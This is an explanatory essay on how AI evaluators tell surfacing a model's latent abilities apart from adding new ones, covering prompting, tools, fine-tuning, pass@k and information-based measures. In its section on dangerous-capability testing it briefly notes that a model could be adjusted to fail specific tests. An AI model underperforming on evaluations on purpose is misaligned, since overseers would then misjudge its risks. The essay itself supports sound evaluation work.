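# Eliciting latent capability versus adding new capability to AI models

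## What is the difference between surfacing an ability and adding one?

A language model is a computer program that takes in and produces text, and most of what it can do comes from training on an enormous amount of writing. How well it does a task also depends on the help it gets. People can word the question differently, give the model documents or software, or train it further. Some of this help surfaces an ability the model already had but wasn't showing, and some adds an ability it lacked. The difference matters most in AI safety, because evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities before its release and then have to work out what other people will be able to do with it.

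### One calculation and four kinds of help

Suppose a doctor wants to know how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. The patient's notes run to several hundred words, and somewhere among them are the two numbers that matter: he is 60 years old, and his blood contains 1.5 milligrams of creatinine, a waste product, per decilitre. For a man whose creatinine level C is above 0.9, the usual estimate is

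142 × (C / 0.9)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^(age)

which comes to about 53 millilitres a minute, for a body of standard size. A person with the formula and a pocket calculator would find this easy. A language model that has to answer straight away must remember the formula, find the right numbers, and work out decimal powers with nowhere to write. It can also remember the wrong formula. This one dates from 2021, and the 2009 version (before its adjustment for race) gives 49.9 for the same man, which is just far enough off to fail if the grader allows an error of 5%.

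*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,047 questions of this sort, covering 55 medical formulas and scoring rules. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 20.8% of them right when it had to give only the answer.

The easiest way to help a model is to improve its prompt, the text it is given as input. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write out its reasoning before answering, its score rose to 37.9%, and a worked example of the same calculation raised it to 50.9%. Writing out the reasoning helps because the model's own words become part of its input, so it can use them as scratch paper. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right with no written steps, but even the leading models can't do five-digit ones unless they write the steps down.

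A calculator also helps. GPT-4 reached 48.5% when it could reason in writing and run small programs, according to a table of published results in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026). Purpose-built calculators seem to do much better than general programming. A medical review, *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, describes an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which calculators made for specific clinical tasks cut the wrong answers of GPT-based systems from 64% to 4.8%. The comparison is slightly unfair because these calculators have the formula built in, so they supply knowledge as well as arithmetic.

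Krohn-Grimberghe pasted a reference document with the relevant formula and its definitions into the prompt of GLM-4.7, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The model's score on 275 questions rose from 36.0% to 85.5%. GLM-4.6V, an older model in the same family, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on the full set of 1,100 questions. Both models could run Python code with or without the document, so access to Python can't explain the gains. Extra instructions on how to reason made almost no further difference.

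The last kind of help is more training. Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 10.8% in the original tests when it reasoned step by step. In the table of published results, it scored 49.2% after training on example questions from the same benchmark. The training method also matters a great deal. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of the same design on four-digit multiplication in two ways. Networks trained the ordinary way, on questions and answers, got less than 1% right. Networks trained with the working written out at first, then gradually removed, got 100%. So a model that still fails after training may just have been trained the wrong way.

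These scores come from different models and different versions of the question set, so they can't be used to rank the four kinds of help. Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's code, including a wrong constant for men in the kidney formula above (0.7 instead of 0.9). But the gains range from about ten points to almost fifty, which is too much for a few wrong answer keys to explain.

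### Model, system, and what people add

The *model* is the trained network. Its behaviour comes from its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A *system* is the model plus everything it runs with, such as software, documents, permissions and other models. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

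An *augmentation* is anything people add to a model after its main training that changes what it can do. The calculator is a *tool*, an outside program or service that the model can call to get a result. *Retrieval* means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input. Krohn-Grimberghe pasted the right page in by hand, so his result is a best case for retrieval, since a real search might return the wrong page. *Fine-tuning* is further training, either by having the model imitate examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. It changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a different model.

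A *scaffold* is a set of prompts and program code that calls the model repeatedly, organises its steps and keeps its notes. The kidney question hardly needs one, but longer jobs do. The simplest scaffold in experiments by METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, let the model choose one action at a time, such as running a command on a computer. Some sources use the term more broadly, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted access to a calculator app as scaffolding. Scaffolds and tools are worth distinguishing because a scaffold can simply rearrange the model's own output and feed it back, while a tool brings in computation from outside.

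A *latent capability* is an ability that a model's weights already support but that doesn't appear in ordinary use. *Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as its weights allow. An *added capability* is one the system has only because an augmentation supplied information, computation or access that the weights lack.

GPT-4's medical scores seem to reflect both surfaced and added ability. On physical measurements, such as a corrected heart-rhythm interval, telling GPT-4 to reason in writing raised its score from 34.6% to 71.3%, and the worked example then added only about six points. On diagnostic rules, written reasoning added about eight points and the example another 25. Khandekar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 already had much of the knowledge it needed for the physical measurements but too little for the diagnostic rules. They are probably right, but the diagnostic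 group had only 60 questions, so the gains there were five more correct answers from written reasoning and another fifteen from the example.

Both prompts and fine-tuning can surface an ability or add one. A formula sheet in a prompt might contain a rule the model never learned, or it might tell the model which of two remembered versions to use. Krohn-Grimberghe lists mix-ups between versions among the most common failures, and his document probably did some of both. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a case that is harder to classify, in which a model that can add also multiplies once the prompt explains how to multiply using addition. The paper leaves open whether the prompt revealed an ability or taught one.

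### Testing for dangerous abilities

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a biological weapon. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), evaluators define a behaviour they don't want, then use a range of techniques, many of them improvised, to try to make the model produce it. Evaluators use a separate test, the alignment evaluation, to find out what a model is inclined to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) proposes a cautious rule for combining the two: treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its own aims were bad.

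The overview of these tests in *FUSE* (2026) includes question sets on hazardous knowledge, realistic tasks that a model must carry out by itself, and the findings that AI companies publish about their own models. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks the procedure into four steps. The evaluator first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model plants in a company's code each month. Next, they choose a stand-in task that resembles the harmful one, and then they get the best possible performance on it. From that performance, they estimate a *bound* on the real harm, meaning a justified upper limit on how well the model will do at the dangerous task.

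Companies base decisions on such results. Several have set capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as abilities, specified in advance, that a developer believes would require extra safety measures. If a model scores below the threshold, the company can release it with fewer safeguards.

All of this depends on inferring from a model's failed test that the deployed system cannot do the task. We first infer that the model lacks the ability, and then that the system therefore lacks it too.

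Suppose estimating kidney function were a dangerous capability. An evaluator asks a model for answers without written reasoning, sees a low score, and reports that the model can't do it. If the formula was in the model's weights all along, the ability was latent and the test was too weak. The first user who asks for written reasoning will get correct estimates, and more elicitation on the same model would have caught the problem. If the formula was never in the weights, the report is correct about the model and would remain so after a thousand more prompts. But once a hospital attaches a formula sheet, the system can do the task. To anticipate this, the evaluator needed to test the model with the sheet attached, or at least consider what such a sheet would supply.

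Evaluators have procedures for the first problem. METR's guidelines (2024) give three reasons not to test a model exactly as it comes. Someone may later modify it, especially if it is stolen or openly released. Users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools. And a developer could have adjusted the model to fail specific tests. METR therefore tells evaluators to sort failures into "spurious" and "real" ones. Spurious failures have an easy general fix, as when a model refuses on ethical grounds or doesn't know today's date, and evaluators should fix them or count the run as a success. Real failures have no obvious fix, and they count as failures if they remain after an honest effort to fix them. METR calls these recommendations informed guesses.

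METR would count a missing kidney formula as a "real" failure, because it puts a lack of task-specific facts in that category. That makes sense for measuring the model, but it is a badly wrong forecast of what a hospital's system will do, since adding one page of text would fix the failure. METR reduces this problem by telling evaluators to supply good tools and the best scaffold available. What they test is therefore already partway to being a system, though it may differ from the one people go on to build.

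### Where the question came from

The worry arose because finished models kept getting better. Until 2023, most forecasts of AI progress concentrated on *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) showed how much developers were gaining after pretraining, for example by teaching models to browse the web. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so far more organisations can afford to improve a leading model than the few that can afford to pretrain one.

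METR then measured the effect on GPT-4, using 195 fairly easy tasks that required some independent action. With the same simple scaffold, the raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of them and the June 2023 version on 30%. OpenAI's later training accounted for the difference. METR also tried better prompts, more tools and a second model to choose between possible actions. These raised the figure to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The raw model's 5% is probably too low, because METR had spent only a day or two on its prompts. Still, an evaluator who tested only the raw model would have badly underestimated the model released to the public. METR's example protocol for evaluators adds a *safety margin*, a gap between the measured score and the danger threshold that leaves room for later improvement.

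The gap between the model that is tested and the system people use has, if anything, become more important since then. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from work done after pretraining and from extra computation when the model is used.

An evaluator usually can't tell from a low score whether an ability is latent or absent. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two cases can produce identical results before further training. They explain that the difference matters because someone with little money and a few examples may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a model a new one takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict.

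## When does a model count as already having an ability?

Suppose a model estimates kidney function correctly once in every thousand attempts. The formula might be stored in the model but rarely retrieved, or the correct answers might be due to chance. More testing can't settle whether the model already had the ability until we decide what counts as having it, and researchers have proposed several definitions that classify cases like this one differently.

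### Would it succeed if it tried?

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional: a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin apply this idea to models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Under their definition, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Other evaluation researchers have since adopted the definition, for example in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025).

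The quotation marks are theirs, and the word doesn't imply that a model has intentions. An output counts as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task explains the output better than the alternatives. They suggest a test that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The output should change when we change something that matters to the task and stay the same when we change something that doesn't. For the kidney patient, raising his age from 60 to 70 should lower the answer from about 53 to about 50, while rewording his notes should not change it. A model that answers 53 because it was told to in the prompt will still answer 53 for the older man, so it fails the test. A model that uses the outdated 2009 formula passes, so it counts as trying to estimate kidney function even though it gets the answer wrong.

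An evaluator who follows this account runs the model on many questions under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that weren't attempts, and checks how often the rest succeed. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. Refusals therefore don't count against the model. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries, and for most tasks doesn't change its success rate when it does try. The evaluator also discounts accidental successes. Harding and Sharadin cite Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, so a high score was weak evidence that it could work out causes.

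The account is less helpful with augmentations. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its design and weights, and treat everything else as background conditions. These include prompts, sampling settings and simple scaffolds, so a better prompt can reveal an ability but not add one. In their view, very complex scaffolding or any fine-tuning makes a new model. But they allow that if an ability appears after only a little fine-tuning, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

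But a formula sheet is also part of the prompt. GLM-4.7's score more than doubled when Krohn-Grimberghe pasted in the right page, and its answers would presumably pass the test for trying, since they would change with the patient's age. So under the definition, GLM-4.7 already has an ability that came at least partly from the page. Harding and Sharadin exclude prompts that let a model succeed just by repeating what the user told it, but applying a formula is more than repeating it. They also count retrieval systems and programs that run the model's code as part of a model's surroundings, so taken literally, a calculator would only be a favorable condition for using an ability the model already has. They call the choice of boundary "largely conventional". A conventional boundary may be fine for comparing models fairly, which is one of their aims, but it isn't enough for separating latent abilities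 from added ones.

They raise another difficulty themselves. Safety training might be so effective that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can produce hate speech. To fix this, they suggest requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, and measuring availability by how probable the action is.

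### A small amount of training

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained examples with subtle bugs, and the gap grew with model size. To call this misalignment rather than a lack of skill, OpenAI's researchers had to show that Codex could write better code, so they needed to define when a model is capable of a task.

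"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" defines a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity, "possibly latent", to perform it. An appendix lists some conditions that would be enough to show this. One is that someone can get the model to do the task with a better prompt, by editing its weights directly, by fine-tuning it on "a much smaller quantity of data" than pretraining used, or with another technique that draws on latent capabilities rather than adding new ones. Another is that the model can do a different task that requires this one.

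These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that meets none of them might still have the ability. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on a few hundred examples and sees no improvement, they may just have picked the wrong training method, as with the multiplication networks that Bai and colleagues trained.

A small amount of training can also give a model something it clearly lacked. Suppose a company invents a random password after a model has finished training. Fine-tuning on a few copies of one sentence would teach the model the password, using far less data than pretraining did, but the model didn't already know it. The kidney formula is a similar case, since it also fits on one line. Chen and colleagues could reply that their wording excludes fine-tuning that adds something new, as the password example does. But then an evaluator would need to know whether a technique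 brings out an existing ability or adds a new one before using the test, which is meant to determine exactly that. The quantity of data is probably a better guide for broad skills, because fifty examples are very unlikely to teach a model to program from nothing. Donoway and colleagues try to improve on counting examples by measuring how many bits of useful information a model gains from them.

Codex itself is an easier case. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, GPT-3 solved none, while Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt at each after training on another 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Starting from a pretrained GPT model made training faster but didn't improve the final results, possibly, Chen and colleagues suspect, because there was so much code to learn from. With this much extra training, the gain isn't evidence that GPT-3 could already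 solve these problems.

### Any chance at all, or enough of a chance

Harding and Sharadin dealt with the model that never tries by asking how probable the action is, and other definitions start from probability. To write text, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling program then picks a token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. The *support* of a model is the set of outputs with probability above zero. A simple definition would be that a model has an ability if a correct output is in its support.

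A language model gives every finite text some probability. The softmax function, which turns the model's scores into token probabilities, never gives exactly zero, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model named UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write any particular 20-token answer about once in 10^100 attempts. If any nonzero probability counts as an ability, UNIFORM can do anything that fits in a piece of text, so this strict definition rules nothing out. Many systems do discard very unlikely tokens before picking, which creates real zeros, but it would be strange if a model lost an ability whenever someone changed that setting.

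Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, use a threshold instead. A question is accessible to the model if p, the total probability of all correct responses, is greater than some small number ε. They use the total because a correct response can usually be worded in many ways. Since p can't be observed directly, they draw a fixed number of responses to each question and record whether any is correct. The questions with at least one correct response make up the model's *empirical support*.

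A short formula gives the chance of catching a rare ability this way. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the model with p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% in one attempt, 9.5% in 100, about 63% in 1,000 and 99.3% in 5,000, with the same weights throughout. The model has the ability if we set the threshold ε at 0.0001, but not if we set it at 0.01.

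A model that usually fails a problem in one attempt may solve it when given many. One HumanEval problem asks for a function to decode text that was encoded by rotating its letters in groups of three. Codex had a 0.5% chance of solving it in one attempt, which implies about a 39% chance of solving it at least once in 100. Across all of HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Wu and colleagues gave a small model a set of dice puzzles, and it solved none of them with one attempt each, 48% with 1,024, and all of them with 8,192.

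A benchmark average can't stand in for p, though. A model that always solves the same tenth of the questions and never solves the rest will score 10% however many attempts it gets. A model with a 10% chance on every question also scores about 10% at first, but it reaches 88% with 20 attempts. Evaluators therefore have to calculate question by question. Even then, as Chen and colleagues show, putting an observed success rate straight into the formula gives a biased estimate. They drew 200 samples per problem, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated the chance that a random k of the 200 would include at least one success:

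1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

A model that fails a question thousands of times may still be able to answer it. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a question 8,192 times in a row, we can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. If the true rate were at that limit, the model would have a 97% chance of answering correctly at least once in 10,000 attempts.

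Successes can also mislead, because pass@k counts a right answer even if the user couldn't have picked it out from the wrong ones. Codex-S, a version of Codex with some further training, solved 77.5% of the problems when researchers generated 100 attempts at each and counted it as solved if any attempt passed the tests. It solved 44.5% when they couldn't use the tests to choose and submitted only the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability. How close an attacker could get to the higher figure depends on how easily they can check each attempt. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, while someone trying to make a pathogen may need a laboratory and several weeks per attempt.

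Some rare successes are also just luck. Wu and colleagues warn that a benchmark may check only the final answer, and over thousands of attempts at a puzzle with a short answer, a model will sometimes get it right through bad reasoning. Under Harding and Sharadin's account, those successes wouldn't count as evidence of an ability. The top of the dice curve is therefore doubtful, since some of those puzzles needed thousands of attempts.

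### What a model can reach in practice

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a broader idea than a single threshold. They define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with limited sampling, search and computation. Training after pretraining counts as elicitation if it makes accessible behaviours more reliable, and as creation if it brings new behaviours within reach. The name of the training method doesn't determine which of the two occurs. A model can learn new behaviours by imitating a stronger model, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point mostly raises or lowers the probabilities it already had.

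They distinguish four regimes, according to how hard the behaviour was to reach before the training:

| Regime | Before training | What it takes to get the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model already produces it in ordinary use | Examples or preferences that make it steadier, as with following instructions or keeping to a format |
| Tail reweighting | It is rare in a single attempt but turns up among many | A way to pick out the rare successes and make them common |
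| Barrier-crossing discovery | It lies behind a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling can't reliably get through | Search, feedback on intermediate steps, tools or interaction with an environment |
| Unsupported | The model gives it no probability | New information, stronger pretraining or a different way of learning |

Tail reweighting is easy to mistake for the creation of a new ability, because making a rare behaviour common can raise scores sharply. Li and Liu suggest checking whether the original model could already do the task with more attempts. By that check, and leaving aside lucky guesses, the original model had a latent ability to solve the dice puzzles, given 8,192 attempts at each.

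The boundary between tail reweighting and barrier-crossing is harder to locate. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. A complete run succeeds about once in a million attempts. But if a program can check each step and make the model repeat it until it is right, the job takes about 40 single-step tries on average, with no change to the weights. The job is therefore out of reach for most people if they can only sample repeatedly, but it was accessible from the start if they can use a step-by-step checker. Li and Liu accept this, and write that the regions depend on the model, the sampling method, the signal used to judge success and the amount of computation.

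Li and Liu define the unsupported regime as the case where the model gives the behaviour zero probability, but they also reject strict support because a softmax gives many sequences at least some probability. The regime makes more sense as a practical limit. The model in the earlier example gives the company's password some probability, but there are about 3 × 10^21 possible passwords of 12 letters and digits, so no realistic amount of sampling would find it.

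### Is the line only a convention?

All the workable definitions depend on a chosen budget. Harding and Sharadin must decide how reliable is enough and how many prompts to try before giving up. Chen and colleagues must decide how much smaller counts as "much smaller". Wu and colleagues choose ε and the number of samples, and Li and Liu's regimes shift with the computation available. A different choice can turn a latent ability into a missing one, so a critic could fairly say that "latent" describes the evaluator's choice of budget more than the model.

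Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make a related objection to evaluations in general, arguing that a score is evidence of a capability only if we already have a theory of what the capability is, and that no theory is strictly better than the others. Most benchmarks report the share of questions answered correctly. Item response theory, used in many school exams, also accounts for how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones, so two models with the same share of correct answers can get different ability estimates. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) accepts that capability depends on how it is measured, and defines it as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol".

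The objection is right that the weights alone don't determine a line, but a line that depends on a choice can still be useful. An evaluator can set the budget to match the person they are worried about. With the earlier model, where p = 0.001, a curious user who asks once has a 0.1% chance of success. A criminal group that can make 1,000 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a 63% chance. If the evaluator is worried about the group, the model counts as having the ability, and stopping the evaluation after 100 attempts would have carried about a 90% chance of missing it.

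This budget depends on how many attempts the person can make, their skill with prompts, whether they can recognise a success, whether they have the weights and can fine-tune them, and the consequences of a failure. Someone who would be caught after one failure has a budget of one attempt, whatever their other resources.

Having a particular person in mind also helps in choosing between theories. The versions that Jo and Wilson try out treat capability as an average over the natural ways of phrasing a question, which suits a developer who wants to know how well the model will work for ordinary users. An attacker will look for the phrasing that works best and keep using it, which is closer to Harding and Sharadin's rule that success under one set of conditions is enough. A model that is safe by the average measure could easily be dangerous once an attacker finds that phrasing.

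Even with a budget, an evaluator can't tell where an ability came from. The page with the kidney formula fits within nearly any budget, but the formula may be missing from the model's weights. Tools raise the same problem, because they can put new results within reach while using little of the budget. An evaluator who only wants to know what an attacker could achieve should include the page. But to find out whether the model already had the ability, the evaluator needs to limit the information that people may bring to the task as well as the number of attempts.

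## Can a measurement tell surfacing from adding?

One training example might bring out something a model has already learned, or it might teach the model a random password it has never seen. The number of examples can't distinguish these cases, but the amount of information the model absorbs from them might. Training should need to supply only a few bits to bring out an ability that is mostly in the weights already, but all of the information for one that is entirely absent. Donoway and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called *excess description length* (EDL), which estimates how many bits of generally useful information a model absorbs from its training examples.

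### How to count the bits

EDL relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns probability p to the correct answer before seeing it, an efficient code can transmit that answer in −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of 25% takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 87% takes about 0.2. This number is the model's *loss*, which training is designed to reduce, so developers usually record it anyway.

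To measure EDL, an evaluator shows the model the first training question, records its loss on the correct answer, and only then trains it on that answer. They repeat this for all n examples and add up the losses. Training can continue for several more passes over the same examples, but only the first pass counts towards the sum. Finally, they measure the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind, multiply it by n, and subtract:

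EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model learns from it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Donoway and colleagues explain the subtraction with a story about two people. Alice has the training questions and answers, while Bob has only the questions. They start with identical copies of a model and agree on how to train it. Alice compresses the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob. They both train on it, then repeat the process for each remaining answer. By the end, Bob has an exact copy of Alice's trained model, and the sum of the losses is the number of bits she sent. Some of those bits were unavoidable because even the finished model can't predict answers perfectly. Subtracting n × L removes them, leaving the information that went into the model.

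Suppose a model's loss on some task starts at 2 bits per example and training brings it down to 0.2. If one example is enough to do this, EDL is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits. If the loss instead falls in a straight line over 1,000 examples, it averages about 1.1 bits per example, which adds up to about 1,100 bits. The finished model would need 0.2 bits for each of 1,000 new examples, or 200 in total, so EDL is about 900 bits. The loss before and after training is the same in both cases, so ordinary test scores wouldn't distinguish them, but EDL differs by a factor of 500.

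One example can improve a model's answers to every later question if the model can already respond in several ways and the example shows which one the user wants. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies. Similarly, a model that has learned both the 2009 and the 2021 kidney formulas, and assigns them equal probability of being the right one, needs one bit of information to choose between them. One patient with the answer 53 instead of 50 would supply that bit, and the model could then use the right formula for every later patient.

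Some theory supports reading the excess as information stored in the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a very similar quantity is an upper limit on the length of a description of the trained network. The proof doesn't apply exactly to EDL, because it subtracts the finished model's loss on the training examples, while EDL uses new examples. The network may also have absorbed less information than the excess, since the proof gives only an upper limit.

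### The shape of the curve

A single EDL figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance how many bits a task should take. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend tracking how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. It falls steadily in elicitation, because examples after the first few add little, but in teaching it rises at first.

The invented case shows both patterns. Each row below is a separate training run, and I assume the loss in the teaching column stays at 0.2 once the model has seen 1,000 examples.

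| Training examples | EDL per example if one example suffices (bits) | EDL per example if the model needs 1,000 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.0018 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.00018 | 0.09 |

The rise happens because many skills have parts. Suppose a model has learned none of the 55 formulas and scoring rules in MedCalc-Bench, and that seeing a formula once is enough to learn it. After ten examples it has seen at most ten of them, so it still fails most new questions, and the subtraction cancels most of the bits it received. As it sees more formulas, its loss on new questions drops and more of the earlier bits count as useful. Donoway and colleagues calculate that, for a task with K equally common parts, EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 × K examples. For 55 formulas that is about 98 examples, by which point the model would have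 seen about 83% of them. After that, most examples repeat a formula it has already learned.

The curve can be misleading, for example when a model has never seen a benchmark's answer format. The model will learn the format quickly, which can make EDL per example fall before the harder part of the task makes it rise. An evaluator who stops early might then mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, which should remove most of the problem.

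A random password of 12 letters and digits carries about 71 bits. If a model learns it from one example, its EDL is about 71 bits after that example and stays there, so EDL per example falls steadily from the start, as it does in elicitation, even though the model didn't know the password beforehand. The total is a better clue than the shape here, since 71 bits is a lot for one short answer, but it is still far less than the 900 bits in the invented teaching case. The rising curve seems to be a sign of learning a skill with many parts, and an isolated fact, such as one missing formula, may not produce it.

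### Random answers and a skill taught in advance

A measure of useful information should be about zero when there is nothing useful to learn. Donoway and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers in the training data, and EDL fell to nearly zero, as the formula predicts. If the correct option on a four-way question is random, each answer takes 2 bits to encode during training, and each new answer still takes 2 bits afterwards. A model may memorise thousands of the shuffled answers, but this doesn't help with new questions, so the difference is zero. EDL therefore doesn't just measure how much training someone did.

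The same check shows that a low EDL can't establish elicitation by itself. EDL is also near zero when training fails to teach what there was to learn. Bai and colleagues' failed attempt to teach small networks multiplication would probably have shown few useful bits, even though another training method worked. Elicitation means a large improvement in performance from few bits, so EDL needs to be read alongside the improvement.

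In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught models a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured EDL on the target task. After this preparation, training on the target task looked like elicitation, where before it had looked like teaching. EDL per example fell instead of rising at first, and the amount of information needed dropped by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers controlled whether the model had the related skill, this is much better evidence than a curve from a model whose knowledge is uncertain.

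These results cover Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). *Bits That Count*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports the same patterns on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from one example were often enough for it to reach a large fraction of its best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

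### How little of the model has to change

Another way to measure the information is to limit where the model can store it. Developers often fine-tune with an *adapter*, most commonly LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small set of new parameters and keeps the model's original weights fixed. An adapter that is too small for the task does worse than fine-tuning the whole model. Donoway and colleagues report that this starts to happen at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit per parameter in teaching.

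By these thresholds, the 1.8-bit task in the invented case would need between 18 and 180 trained parameters, and the 900-bit task would need up to about 900. The tasks differ less in parameters than in bits because elicitation seems to use parameters much less efficiently.

It isn't clear why. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that adapters on a small model can store 2.0 to 3.4 bits of arbitrary text per trained parameter. The teaching threshold is at least in the same range, so those adapters may be running out of storage. But an adapter that falls behind at 0.1 bits per parameter has most of its storage unused, so something else must be limiting it. Donoway and colleagues say the theory behind the thresholds and their precise values remain open questions. For now, I would treat the thresholds as rough regularities and not use them to classify a borderline case.

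*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) tested extremely small changes to models by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training just 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. The share of the gap recovered followed a smooth S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across different tasks, model sizes and model families.

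A hundred randomly chosen parameters seem too few to contain a broad skill like reading comprehension, so most of that skill must already have been in the model. The argument is weaker for short facts. A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each can hold 1,600 bits, and the kidney formula takes about 30 characters, or roughly 250 bits, to write down. The formula would fit, though training might not be able to store it in randomly chosen parameters.

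In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with only 13 trained parameters (26 bytes) to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) measured 77.6% for Qwen2.5-7B (probably the same model) before any fine-tuning, so the training may have added only about 13 percentage points.

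Morris and colleagues also found that training on written solutions needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger, counted in parameters, to reach the same performance. The model and the task were the same, so the ability must have been equally latent in both cases, which makes the size of the change an unreliable measure of how much ability was latent. The smaller figure is more informative because it shows that a tiny change is enough, whereas the larger one may only show that the training method was inefficient. Researchers still dispute, however, whether reinforcement learning ever does more than surface abilities.

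### Putting prompts on the same scale

EDL only applies to training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that also covers prompts. The measure is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The program might contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or the weights of an adapter, so all three can be compared on one scale.

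Some of these programs are very short. The pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length ones, and adapters when length hardly mattered.

The last few points can require a far longer program, though. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs barely improved on that. The score of a smaller model, SmolLM3, levelled off only at about 6 gigabytes. So whether an ability counts as latent can depend on the score required. A half-kilobyte program was enough for most of Olmo3-32B's performance on school maths, but it may not be enough for the rest. Any claim that an ability is latent should therefore state a pass mark as well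 as the budget of attempts.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues can only report the length of the shortest one they found, which is an upper limit. One short program is enough to show that an ability is easy to reach. Safety evaluators usually want to conclude that an ability is hard to reach, and an upper limit can't show that because someone may find a shorter program later.

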